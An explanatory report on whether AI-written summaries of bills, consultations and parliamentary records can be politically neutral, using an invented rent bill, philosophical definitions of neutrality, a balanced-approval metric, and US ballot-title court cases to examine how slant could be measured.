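# Can AI summaries of government documents be neutral, and how would we measure it

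## Government documents and the machines that summarise them

An AI summary of a government document is a short text that a language model writes from a longer official one. A language model, or LLM, is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Civil servants use these summaries to follow parliaments and to work through public responses to consultations. Citizens see them in chatbots and above search results. Some summaries contain errors, which a checker can look for by comparing the summary with the source. Slant is harder to identify, because a three-sentence summary of a ninety-page bill leaves out nearly all of it, and people who would vote differently on the bill tend to disagree about what the summary should include.

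### The documents and their readers

A bill is a proposed law that a legislature has yet to pass, and few people without legal training can read one easily. Many bills amend older laws, so their text consists largely of instructions to strike or insert words, which mean little without the older law to hand. Barbara Perkins leads the team that writes the official summaries of bills in the US Congress, at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's in-house research body. In the Library of Congress's *A Congress.gov Interview with Barbara Perkins, Head, Legislative Analysis and Services Section*, she says that lawyers write legislation for other lawyers, and that her analysts work out what a bill does and summarise the main points in plain English. Legis1 reported in June 2026 that more than 15,000 bills had been introduced in the current Congress. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*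 (2026) reports that CRS has a backlog and mostly needs help with bills that never reach the floor, but that fewer than 3% of the AI summaries CRS tested met its standards.

In Arizona, the research staff of each legislative chamber publish a yearly volume summarising everything the legislature approved, including bills the governor then vetoed. The Senate's volume is called the Spiel and the House's is called the Book. The Arizona Legislature's *Session Summaries* page includes a warning that the summaries are not an exhaustive analysis.

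Regulations are detailed rules that agencies write under the authority of a law. Each one produces two bodies of text, the rule itself and the public's responses to the draft. American agencies call these responses comments, and a single proposed rule can draw thousands. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy the comments, clip them out and sort the clippings into categories. Britain collects similar responses through about 500 public consultations a year. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) says in *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* that analysing one consultation by hand can take months and cost up to £100,000.

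Hansard, the official record of what members say at Westminster, also grows with every sitting day, and civil servants have long had to read through it to find passages relevant to their own policy. DSIT's *Parlex* describes a tool that searches this record and summarises what it finds. About 400 civil servants had registered for the pilot by December 2025. Some work in ministers' private offices and use the tool to prepare briefings. Others work in the teams that take a bill through Parliament and want to know how members feel about the bill.

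Both officials and voters use AI to help them read government documents. Maryland's state government runs a tool that downloads new bills, amendments and cost estimates every night and writes plain-language summaries for its agencies. The Maryland State Innovation Team's *Maryland Legi-Assist* explains that the tool also scores every bill for its relevance to each of more than 120 state bodies. That score may determine whether anyone at an agency opens the bill. Californians had 14 ballot propositions to research in the autumn of 2026, and Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) connects that load with the turn to chatbots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It also cites the Pew Research Center's finding that about half of American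 adults use chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them.

Most of these readers will see only the summary. In a consultation this is almost unavoidable, because no minister will read several thousand responses before deciding. Readers of bills and debates could go back to the original, and DSIT urges users of Parlex to do so and never to treat a generated summary as a definitive source. But DSIT also presents the tool as cutting research from hours to minutes, and a user who reads the debates loses most of that saving. For search pages, the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) mentions research suggesting that people click on news links much less often when an AI summary appears above them. The same may be happening in local government. David Rau, in Route Fifty's *When AI explains local government,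 authority gets blurred*, writes that many residents now first see civic information as an AI summary, but he offers no figures.

### How a language model writes a summary

The software around the model joins the prompt and the document into one string of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the whole string to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the string and runs the computation again on the longer string. Repeating these steps generates new wording until the model produces a marker for the end of the answer.

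Many current models first write working notes by the same procedure, and for a bill those notes may well list what the bill does. But the procedure has no fixed rule about which parts of a bill matter. The probabilities depend on the document, the prompt and the model's training. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, then adjust it to give the kind of answer that they or their raters prefer. If most writing about rent laws opens with the cap on rents, a model's summary of a rent law will probably open there too, even if nobody asked it to.

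Prompts deserve more attention than they usually get, because the people who write them decide a good deal about a summary before the model runs. Brazil's parliament has a family of AI tools named Ulysses, which PSA Parliaments calls perhaps the most comprehensive example of AI in a legislature. One of these tools drafts summaries for the consultants who advise members on bills. According to OECD's *Ulysses* (2026), the consultants agreed on rules for how a summary begins, how many words it may have and how it brings in other laws that the bill cites. The word limit determines how much of the bill has to be left out. In Parlex, the prompt can also include the user's role and task, so two officials who run the same search may receive different summaries. This can give each official exactly what they need, but it can also go wrong. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour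 at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that pushes users further in the direction they already leaned.

Before a model can summarise a document, someone has to get the contents into it intact. The Ulysses developers had to extract text and tables from word-processor files, PDFs and scanned images. Maryland's tool has to handle strikethroughs, which in a bill mark the words that the legislature means to delete. Software that drops the line but keeps the words would give the model repealed law as if it were still in force. Length is also a limit, because each model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window. LexisNexis, whose State Net database now attaches an AI summary to new bills and regulations, produces one only for documents of between 1,500 and 500,000 characters. The upper limit is about the length of a novel, and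 the range covers more than 95% of the bills in the database.

Extractive summarisation scores the sentences of a document and copies out the highest-scoring ones word for word. Abstractive summarisation puts the content into new words, and language models do this unless the prompt tells them to quote. An extractive summary cannot misquote, but it can take sentences out of context or pick ones that suit one side. A more basic weakness is that some sentences in legislation are useless on their own, such as one that orders the reader to strike "ten" from section 12(b) and insert "five". Explaining what the "ten" was requires words that are not in the bill, and another writer could choose different ones. Parlex offers both a ranked list of verbatim excerpts with links to the record and an optional AI-written summary, with citations, inside a pink border.

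The number of source documents also matters. State Net makes one summary for each version of each bill. The Ulysses tool makes a single summary from a bill, its justification, its amendments, any approved substitute text and the other bills attached to it, a set of documents that grows as the bill progresses. Larger sources, such as years of Hansard, have to be searched first. Parlex converts each text and the user's query into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then retrieves the texts nearest to the query, ranks them and passes them to the model (GPT-4o in the pilot) to summarise. DSIT acknowledges that the search may miss relevant material. A speech that the search misses will be absent from the summary, however fairly the model treats the rest. Readers of a summary of many documents will also want to know how common each view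 was, such as whether it came from four people or four hundred.

### Present use

In June 2026, an amendment summary that Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida had submitted to the House Rules Committee was found to contain the phrase "Claude responded", a reference to Anthropic's chatbot. Luna replied that "most staff" use AI, FedScoop reported. She denied that her team had used Claude to work on draft legislation and said it had only checked spelling and grammar, according to Cooper (2026), in *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling*. The phrase shows that someone pasted in a chatbot's output, but not how much of the summary the chatbot wrote. Other legislators are open about using AI. Hult (2026), in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*, describes a South Dakota representative who told his colleagues on 5 February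 that he was not qualified to know the answer on off-label prescribing, then read parts of Google's AI summary on the subject aloud to the House in support of a drug bill.

The British government has built a tool called Consult to analyse consultation responses. According to the guidance page *Consult* (2026), published on 22 July, demand exceeds capacity, so civil servants can join a waiting list, and a rollout across government is due in 2027. In the United States, a regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency is piloting generative AI to summarise public comments and draft the replies. The National Law Review reports that the agency does not class this as a high-impact use, on the ground that the output is not the "principal basis" for any decision. That description seems fair only if officials also read the comments.

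Search engines reach the most people. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, analysed more than 17,000 Google results gathered in Australia between April and June 2025. Nearly half of the searches on politics and news produced an AI Overview, Google's summary at the top of the page. The ADM+S Centre reported in May 2026 that searches about political issues produced longer and more structured summaries than searches for political news, often with no prominent source links in the text. Google may well have changed the feature since the data were gathered.

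### An invented bill

The rest of this report uses the invented bill below as its running example, because real bills are too long to remember and readers already have opinions about them. The bill has six provisions. A provision is one separate thing that a legal text does, such as impose a duty, grant a right, create an exemption, or set a penalty or an expiry date.

1. Landlords may raise rents by no more than 5% a year.
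2. Buildings less than 15 years old are exempt.
3. A $40 million fund helps landlords pay for repairs.
4. Tenants may withhold rent over unrepaired defects.
5. Landlords who break the rules face fines of up to $10,000.
6. The law expires after four years.

Suppose that two language models, or one model with two different prompts, produce these summaries of it:

> Summary A: The bill protects tenants by limiting rent rises and lets them withhold rent over unrepaired defects.
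>
> Summary B: The bill imposes price controls on rental housing and fines landlords up to $10,000.

A lawyer who checked both summaries against the bill would find it hard to call either one false. She might question "protects", because whether the rent cap will help tenants is a forecast. She might also question "price controls", since a legal limit on rent increases is a price control in the ordinary economic sense, but the phrase is also the one an opponent of the bill would use first. Both summaries begin with provision 1 and leave out the 5% figure, so a reader of either could think the bill freezes rents entirely. A then describes the tenant's new right, and B describes the landlord's new risk.

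A's writer could argue that the bill exists for tenants, who need to know what they may now do. B's could answer that people most need to hear about a law when it can cost them $10,000. Neither defence explains why both summaries omit the repair fund, the exemption and the expiry date. Two opposed summaries therefore do not add up to a full one. A landlord who read both would still not know that $40 million was on offer, that his ten-year-old building was exempt, or that the scheme would lapse in four years.

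A summary of this bill can easily avoid choosing among its six provisions by listing them all in about fifty words. A bill of 500,000 characters may have hundreds of provisions, and its summary has to leave most of them out.

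## What "neutral" can mean, and whether any summary can be it

A tenants' group and a landlords' association could both call a summary of the rent bill biased and mean different things. The tenants might suspect the writer's motives, while the landlords might have counted the missing provisions. No definition of neutrality has wide acceptance across disciplines, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* People use the word for summaries in at least five senses:

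- A summary is neutral in intention if whoever produced it had no wish to persuade.
- It is neutral in procedure if the writer followed the same rules as for any other text, whatever its politics.
- It is neutral in content if the space it gives each matter is proportionate to the source.
- It is neutral in effect if readers' opinions do not shift.
- It is neutral in reception if readers who disagree about the bill both call the summary fair.

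### The five senses on the rent bill

A writer's intention is hard to infer from a summary. A lobbyist could have written Summary A, which opens with protection for tenants, but so could a housing adviser who thinks of tenants first. People disagree about whether language models have intentions, and the official who wrote the prompt may never have thought about rents, so an AI summary can pass this test almost by default. A text can also fail the test and still be better than A or B. For example, a landlords' lobbyist might publish all six provisions in order, hoping they will turn readers against the bill.

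The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a similar difficulty in the debate over whether a state should be neutral between ideas of the good life. Officials' aims are not always visible, and one official may have several, so some philosophers judge the reasons officials give in public instead. Summary B's writer has a reason that a supporter of the bill could accept, which is that people need to hear about a $10,000 fine. But Patten and Kramer object that a state could have a neutral reason for promoting one religion, such as keeping civil peace, and still not be neutral. Likewise, a housing ministry could open every summary with a bill's benefits because people then claim more of the help on offer. The reason is respectable, but the summaries would still be slanted toward the ministry's bills.

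Both A and B could be neutral in procedure. A rule to open with whoever gains a right would produce something like A, and the same rule would put landlords first in a summary of a bill that speeds up evictions. A rule to open with prohibitions and penalties would produce something like B. This rule is just as consistent, but it would make most regulation look like a burden and draw little attention to the downsides of most tax cuts. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) call consistent treatment of users and topics "uniform neutrality", and they accept that a uniform system can still give biased answers.

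Current models are not even reliably consistent. *Clash of Languages* (2026) covers 11 models, 16 prompting languages and 14 political topics, and finds that the language of the prompt moved the neutral point about three times as much as the choice of model did. Nearly all of that shift depended on the combination of language and topic, so a developer cannot cancel it with one fixed correction per language. Summaries may well vary less than responses to the open-ended requests used in the experiment, because the source constrains them, but a government that publishes in several languages would still want to check.

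A and B fail equally on content because each covers only two of the six provisions, whereas a list of all six would pass. A covers the rent cap and the right to withhold rent, while B covers the rent cap and the fines. Counting provisions therefore does not reveal that the two summaries lean in opposite directions.

A reader new to the bill would probably like it more after reading A and less after reading B, and experiments can measure such shifts. But zero shift is an odd target. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) points out that a developer could train a model to have no effect on voting intentions, but the model would hide good arguments, or even lie, to keep people from changing their minds. If opponents of the rent bill soften when they learn that it expires after four years, a summary with no effect on them would have to leave out the expiry date.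 Philosophers who defend state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. A more sensible baseline would be the opinion that the same readers would form from reading the whole bill.

Landlords would object to A and tenants to B, so neither is neutral in reception. A careful summary might not be either. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see balanced coverage as biased against them. Opposed readers may also accept a summary that leaves out something important. Suppose both groups accept the sentence "The bill caps rent rises at 5% a year and fines landlords who break the rules." If they haven't read the bill, they can't object that the sentence omits the exemption for newer buildings, which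 may determine whether the bill applies to them at all. Approval from opposed readers is much stronger evidence of neutrality when they know what the summary left out.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be politically neutral, because the moderate ground between left and right is itself a political position, silence favours whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality presupposes values such as tolerance and civility. They add that the training data and the people who rate a model's answers have leanings, and that because a model picks its words by probability, it can be neutral on average and still slanted in a particular answer. Brookings also calls true neutrality unattainable, but it mostly relays a Stanford analysis that gives much the same reasons.

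These arguments mostly concern chatbots that answer political questions. A summary has a narrower job. It can report a 5% cap on rent rises without any position on rent control, moderate or otherwise. But it also has to compress, and compression gives rise to an argument of its own:

1. Every summary leaves something out.
2. To leave something out, the writer has to judge what is important.
3. Judgements of importance depend on values.
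4. So every summary favours some values over others.

Stray reaches the middle steps of the argument through the history of journalism. Reporters who promise to "just present the facts" still need a way to decide which facts matter most. Even very biased outlets rarely need to lie, because they can choose which true facts to report.

The first premise, that every summary omits something, is true but fairly harmless for a short bill. Even a list of the rent bill's six provisions would leave out how a tenant proves that a defect exists, but perhaps no reader on either side would miss that detail. Omission is a real constraint when the bill is long. A web page with expandable headings would ease that constraint, though somebody would still have to choose the headings.

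**Does omission need a judgement of importance?** A mechanical rule might avoid one, such as giving each part of a bill space in proportion to its word count. Suppose a bill has forty pages of definitions, about 16,000 words, and one twelve-word line that abolishes a court. A 200-word summary has one word for every 80 in the bill, so the line about the court would get 0.15 of a word, which in practice means it is left out. The summary would need more than 1,300 words to give that line a single word.

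This summary passes several of the tests. Whoever applies the rule is not trying to persuade anyone, the rule is the same for every bill, and the content is proportionate to the source. But the summary is useless, and it helps anyone who hoped the public would not notice the end of the court. Drafters who knew the rule could bury any provision under extra definitions. Drawing provisions by lot would be harder to exploit, but a lottery is as likely to pick a definition as the provision that ends the court. Choosing either rule still involves a judgement about what is important, made once for all bills and made badly.

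Supporters and opponents of the court would both put its abolition first, which suggests that importance sometimes depends on something firmer than values. It could depend on legal effect, meaning how much a provision changes what people may do, must do or can be made to suffer. The court's abolition would then rank first, and a definition would matter only through the provisions that use it. In the rent bill, the expiry date would move up, because expiry ends everything else. Ranking by legal effect also gives a reason to drop the word "protects" from A, because it forecasts the bill's results instead of stating what the bill changes in law.

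Ranking changes by legal effect settles the top and bottom of the list but leaves much of the contested middle open. The right to withhold rent benefits every tenant with an unrepaired defect, while the fines fall heavily on a few landlords. Which change is larger depends on whether one counts people, money or severity, and tenants and landlords would probably count differently. The repair fund is also hard to rank, because it changes few legal duties but moves $40 million.

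Agreement among opposed readers can do some of the remaining work. Suppose that tenants, asked for the three most important provisions, choose the cap, the right to withhold rent and the expiry date, and that landlords choose the cap, the fines and the expiry date. The cap and the expiry date go in without a victory for anyone. The other two go in together or stay out together. A possible result is:

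> Landlords may raise rents by no more than 5% a year for the next four years. Tenants may withhold rent over unrepaired defects, and landlords who break the rules face fines of up to $10,000.

This is clearly better than A or B, but it depends on who took part. A developer deciding whether to build flats would have chosen the exemption for new buildings, but nobody asked any developers.

Another objection is that importance does depend on values, but that this doesn't make it arbitrary. Levine, in *putting facts, values, and strategies together*, criticises the idea that people first collect neutral facts and then impose opinions on them. Drawing on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, he argues that people can reason about values as well as data, and that it is right, for instance, to count longer lives as a good thing. By the same reasoning, a summariser who left out the court because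 they found definitions more interesting would be making a mistake, not just expressing a preference.

*Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* (2023) also explains Sen's notion of "positional objectivity", in which observers see the same thing from the same position and different things from different positions. Nearly any tenant would notice the right to withhold rent. That is a fact about how the bill affects tenants, and a researcher could check it. So a summary headed "What this bill means for tenants" could select details by tenants' concerns and still be honest. The trouble with A is that it selects details this way but is presented as a summary for everyone.

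A summary can favour some values without favouring a side. One that opens with the abolition of a court favours the idea that citizens should know what their legislature does, which people on both sides can hold. Fisher and colleagues themselves acknowledge, in discussing alternative views, that a form of neutrality may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance.

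In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger describes neutrality as relative to a scope, the range of opinions among which a text takes no side. An encyclopedia of American politics can take the right to own firearms for granted and still be neutral about which restrictions are proper. The same words would look biased in an encyclopedia of British politics. Similarly, a summary of the rent bill could be neutral between landlords and tenants while taking for granted that homes can have private owners and that legislatures may regulate them.

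The four-step argument therefore rules out neutrality between all conceivable values, which hardly anyone expects from a bill summary, but not neutrality between the supporters and opponents of a particular bill. Whether a writer can achieve the latter will vary from bill to bill, and people can test it.

### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Here is roughly how each would apply to the rent bill, along with its main drawback.

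| Technique | On the rent bill | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The tool declines to summarise the bill | Tenants may not learn of a right they have |
| Avoidance | The tool gives only the bill's title, sponsor and date | Readers learn little about the bill |
| Reasonable pluralism | One text sets out both the tenants' and the landlords' view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and the text grows |
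| Output transparency | Summary A carries a label, "written from the tenant's side" | Readers who know of a slant can still be open to its influence |
| Uniform neutrality | The tool applies the same rules to every bill and user | Users lose tailoring, and the rules themselves may lean |
| Reflective neutrality | Tenants receive A and landlords receive B | Readers get their existing views back |
| System transparency | The provider publishes its prompt and the results of bias tests | Disclosure leaves the bias in place |
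| Neutrality through diversity | Rival tools publish A and B | Contradictory summaries may confuse people, and few may compare them |

Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, doing well on everything except user control.

Pluralism and diversity look weaker for summaries than for opinions. Both rely on opposed voices to fill each other's gaps, but A and B have three gaps in common. Opposing sides may both leave out a provision that neither has a reason to mention. Reflective neutrality also poses a particular problem inside government. Britain's Parlex can already tailor a summary to an official's role. If such tailoring extended to political views, two officials could arrive at the same meeting with different accounts of one bill.

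"Approximation" also implies a distance from neutrality, and Fisher and colleagues offer no single scale for measuring it. Stray had proposed one a month earlier, which he calls maximum equal approval. He says that on a controversial question, the model should give the answer that equal shares of each side approve, with those shares as large as possible. People approve an answer if they say it fairly includes their side's perspective.

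In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn the proposal into a formula, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' average approval of a text, from 0 to 1. They discard a text if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the remaining texts, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they choose the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

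Suppose tenants and landlords score A at 0.8 and 0.4, B at 0.4 and 0.8, and the full list of provisions at 0.70 and 0.68. A fourth text gives only the bill's title and scores 0.3 with both groups. The title has no gap, but both groups score the full list higher, so the title is not on the frontier. Of the other three texts, the full list has the smallest gap, so the formula selects it. Without the frontier, the formula would select the title, even though both groups gave it their lowest score.

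Stray and colleagues then had 7,434 Americans rate chatbot answers on 20 contested policy issues, such as abortion and gun control. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The most successful format gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence on the trade-offs. It was the best answer on 60% of the issues, and the two sides' average scores for it differed by only 0.01. On average, people gave up less than 0.10 of approval compared with an answer that argued only for their own side. The loss was much larger on abortion, at 0.26 among conservatives. Some people object to any hearing for the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

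This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same text about it. It doesn't affect the philosophical point, because equal approval also rests on a value, equal respect for people who disagree, which Stray and colleagues openly defend. They also answer the worry that formal equality preserves the stronger side's power. They reply that their rule gives a small group as much say as a large one, and that people often dispute which side has more power.

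To use the method on bill summaries, raters would first need a list of the bill's provisions. Participants judging an answer about gun control could tell whether it included their own view, but someone who has never seen the rent bill wouldn't notice if a summary left out the repair fund. Raters would also have to come from both sides. On average, participants rated the balanced answer only slightly less fair than one that argued solely for their own side, so a "fair" rating from one side is weak evidence of neutrality.

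### Due weight and false balance

Maximum equal approval gives each side the same say whatever its size, whereas Wikipedia has moved towards representing views in proportion. Under an early version of its neutral point of view policy, editors were supposed to write text that supporters and opponents could agree on, though the policy stated that complete agreement was impossible. Under the current version, which Sanger quotes in order to attack it, editors should represent "fairly, proportionately" all the significant views in reliable sources, a principle Wikipedians call due weight.

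It is meant to prevent false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. Andrew Hall gives an example in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. In February 2024, when asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm, Google's Gemini replied that each person must decide. Rules that require balance can also backfire. From 1949, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, and many people believe that stations responded by avoiding controversy. Hall thinks a model should describe the main positions where evidence is mixed or values conflict, and state the answer where the evidence is overwhelming.

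Sanger objects that well-informed people disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable, so an editor who settles those questions in advance has already taken a side. He cites Wikipedia's treatment of the theory that the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory, which editors for some years either kept out of articles or labelled a conspiracy theory. Sanger is a campaigner, and many editors would dispute his examples, but he is right that "proportionate" means little until someone has decided what to count. His own standard, that readers should be unable to tell which side the writer takes, is too weak for summaries, because the word-count summary that omits the court would meet it.

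A bill's operative text sets out duties and rights rather than opinions, so a summary that keeps to what the bill does largely avoids false balance. The risk grows when the writer adds what supporters and critics say. Giving both sides equal space could mislead readers on a question of evidence, such as whether a rent cap reduces the building of rental homes, if the research leans one way. Equal space is easier to defend on a question of values, such as whether landlords should bear the cost of cheaper rents.

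A consultation summary cannot avoid this problem, because its source is the respondents' views. Suppose that 950 tenants support the rent bill and 50 landlords oppose it. Giving each side a paragraph of equal length would hide the 19-to-1 majority. In a 200-word summary with space divided in proportion to numbers, the landlords would get ten words, which may be too few to explain that the draft accidentally caps the price of hotel rooms. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which views to include by a method that guarantees representation to any cohesive group above a certain size. If the summary has room for four views and there are 1,000 respondents, that size is 250, so the landlords could still be left out.

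A better summary would state the numbers, 950 and 50, and then separately give each argument the space it needs. It would then include a sentence on the hotel rooms even if only one landlord had noticed them, provided that whoever wrote the summary or its prompt recognised that the point mattered.

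## Standards that official summaries already have to meet

Some governments were checking official summaries for slant long before language models could write them. In Missouri, Oregon and Utah, citizens who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law, called an initiative, to a statewide vote. In Missouri and Oregon, an initiative can also propose a constitutional amendment. Voters see a short official summary of the initiative on the ballot, called the ballot title. People who think the wording will mislead voters can challenge it in court, so judges have had to decide when an accurate summary is still unfair.

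### The tests for ballot titles

In *Missourians Against Human Cloning v. Carnahan*, Judge Smart traces Missouri's test to a 1909 statute that required the attorney general to set politics aside and give "a true and impartial statement of the purpose of the measure". The tests in all three states still resemble that standard. The word limits below are from the years shown, and legislatures may have changed them since.

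| State | Who writes the title | What the law asks for | Word limit | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | Secretary of State | Language "neither intentionally argumentative nor likely to create prejudice" for or against the measure | 100 (2005) | Any citizen |
| Oregon | Attorney General | A "concise and impartial statement of the purpose of the measure" | 75 (1979) | Voters who commented on the draft |
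| Utah | The legislature's research and legal office | A "true and impartial statement of the purpose of the measure" | 100 (1999) | At least three of the measure's sponsors |

In Missouri and Oregon, someone challenging a ballot title has to show that it is "insufficient" or "unfair". Missouri's judges take "insufficient" to mean inadequate and "unfair" to mean marked by "injustice, partiality, or deception", according to the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Missourians Against Human Cloning, et al., Appellants v. Robin Carnahan* (2006). Oregon's Supreme Court may not change a title merely because the judges could write a better one, according to a 1977 ruling cited in the case notes to Oregon Revised Statutes' *Procedure for elector dissatisfied with ballot title of state measure*. One measure can therefore have many lawful titles, and the official chooses among them.

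### "Ban human cloning"

In 2005 a coalition proposed an amendment to Missouri's constitution that would protect any stem cell research allowed by federal law. One technique it had in mind, somatic cell nuclear transfer, replaces an egg's nucleus with one from an ordinary body cell. Within about five days, the resulting cell divides into a ball of some 150 cells, from which researchers hope to take stem cells. In theory, a doctor could instead implant the ball in a womb, where it might grow into a child with the genes of the person who donated the body cell. The amendment protected the research, prohibited the implantation, and defined only the implantation as human cloning.

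The Secretary of State's summary told voters that the measure would "ban human cloning or attempted cloning". Opponents believed that cloning happens as soon as the egg and the body cell fuse, so they thought the measure protected cloning. They wanted the summary to say that the measure would ban cloning "to produce children" but allow it for biomedical research.

Two of the three appeal judges upheld the summary. The opponents had conceded that it was consistent with the measure's text, and the measure did ban cloning as it defined the term. The majority held that choosing the other definition would bring the court close to ruling on the measure's merits. They allowed an exception for measures whose language is so absurd or unsupportable that summarising it without explanation would deceive voters.

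Smart dissented in part. He noted that the Secretary had taken the summary from wording the coalition suggested, and that the coalition's brochure said people sometimes called nuclear transfer "therapeutic cloning". Someone who opposed all nuclear transfer could vote yes, believing the measure would stop it. Smart was willing to leave the phrase on the petitions, because each came with the full text and signers could look up the definition. Voters in the booth had no text and nobody to ask, so for the ballot he would have added "reproductive" before "human cloning". The summary had room for the extra word, at 91 words long.

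The amendment is an example of a loaded source, a document whose title, terms or stated purposes are worded in its favor. The rent bill could easily become one if its sponsors defined any rise above 5% as "rent gouging". Under the majority's reasoning, a summary could then probably say that the bill "bans rent gouging". That would be faithful to the bill, but a tenant who considers a 4% rise gouging would expect protection that the bill doesn't give.

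Smart's argument seems a better guide for AI summaries than the majority's, because many of their readers are in the same position as the voter in the booth. The majority was right to worry about judges picking a side's vocabulary, but a summariser can often avoid the disputed term by stating the rule, for example by saying that landlords may raise rents by no more than 5% a year.

### Emphasis, omissions and forecasts

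The Utah Supreme Court went further than Missouri's judges in *Stavros v. Office of Legislative Research & General Counsel* (2000), where it rejected two titles that contained little or nothing false. One was for an initiative on forfeiture, the seizure and sale of property involved in crime. Its sponsors mainly wanted to protect owners who had no part in the crime. They also wanted the proceeds to go to schools instead of law enforcement, to remove an incentive to seize property.

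The title written by the legislature's research office mentioned neither aim. It said the measure would give owners more protection, "including persons accused of any of the specified crimes", and change how the proceeds were distributed. The second of its two main headings described a cut in fines for racketeering. The court accepted that these details were arguably accurate but found them misleading. Accused people already had most of the protections, so mentioning them was "undue emphasis". Giving racketeering one of the two main headings made a side effect look as important as the main change.

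The judges wrote a replacement of exactly 100 words. It opened with innocent owners, mentioned schools and left out racketeering. Chief Justice Howe dissented, arguing that a measure with several purposes has no single correct summary and that the court should have amended the office's draft instead of replacing it. The replacement partly supports his argument, since a voter worried about organised crime might have wanted to know about the lower fines.

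Only a measure's sponsors could appeal under the procedure in that case, so the court heard only complaints that a title was too hostile to the measure. The court also started from the sponsors' account of the measure's purpose, though it disregarded that account where the text contradicted it. Any system that corrects summaries in response to complaints could develop a similar bias if one side is better placed to complain.

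The other rejected title concerned an initiative to make English the language of state and local government. The office had written that English would become "the official language of Utah", which was broader than the initiative's text, and had described the exceptions only as "with specified exceptions". The court's version listed them, including public safety, health, education, some court proceedings, tourism and libraries. By the same standard, a summary of the rent bill should mention the exemption for newer buildings, because without it the cap looks broader than it is.

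Oregon's courts have dealt more directly with omissions forced by length. In *Priestley v. Paulus* (1979), the state's Supreme Court recognised that 75 words may not be enough to mention every subject in a measure, so the writer must choose which to leave out. In *Crumpton v. Keisling* (1993), it held that a title for a complex measure still substantially complied with the law when the word limit prevented it from covering everything. The limit could excuse almost any single omission from a summary of a bill with hundreds of provisions, but not from a summary of the rent bill, whose six provisions fit into about fifty words. The Oregon Revised Statutes case notes on the two rulings give no method for choosing what to drop.

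Smart cites a 1962 case in which the Missouri Supreme Court upheld a title that exceeded the word limit because the extra words were needed to avoid misleading voters. Developers could similarly let a summariser exceed its word limit when a shorter summary would mislead.

A 2024 dispute in Utah involved a much larger omission. State legislators had proposed Amendment D, which would have let them amend or repeal any law that voters passed by initiative. The ballot wording asked whether to "strengthen the initiative process" and described the change in power only as "clarifying" who could amend laws. In September the Utah Supreme Court declared the amendment void because the wording did not present it clearly to voters and because the legislature had failed to publish the text in newspapers as the constitution required.

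Courts treat forecasts less consistently. In 1989 Oregon's Attorney General picked two of a measure's many possible side effects to mention in its title, and the court removed both. In 1994 a Missouri court allowed a cost summary that predicted state and local spending cuts of $1 billion to $5 billion a year and named prisons, schools and other services that the cuts would affect. The court allowed it because those services had faced cuts the year before, so the prediction had some basis in evidence.

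A writer following Oregon's approach would probably leave out the claim that the rent bill's cap will reduce the building of rental homes, while a writer following Missouri's could include it if the research supported it. Oregon's approach is safer for a model that sees only the bill, because the bill contains no evidence about the cap's effect on construction.

### The CRS standard and its AI test

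The Congressional Research Service, which writes the official bill summaries for Congress, has promised its readers confidentiality, objectivity, nonpartisanship, authoritativeness and timeliness. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that these promises can conflict. A member who wants a fully cited memo at very short notice may get only the most urgent facts, but Donfried promised those facts would be accurate.

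Bill summaries must also explain how a bill would change the law, as well as what the bill does, according to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*, which reports from the hearing. If a state already capped rent rises at 7%, for example, a summary of the rent bill would say that the cap falls from 7% to 5%. A program that has only the bill's text could not make that comparison. Twelve analysts do this work for all of Congress.

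CRS hoped AI would help with its backlog. In March 2024 its interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House panel that CRS planned to develop five models for summarising bills. He also said that AI summaries published by Politico "did not pass the test" when CRS checked examples for accuracy, according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*.

The agency then tested six products based on language models. The products generated about 3,000 summaries of roughly 1,000 bills, and CRS employees judged them on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Fewer than 3% were good enough to publish. FedScoop reported that members of the committee were "stunned" by the result.

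The figure is striking, but it combines four criteria that measure different things:

- Accuracy concerns whether the summary's statements are correct.
- Coherence concerns whether the text hangs together.
- Relevance concerns the choice of content.
- Objectivity is the criterion closest to slant, although a poor choice of content can also favour one side.

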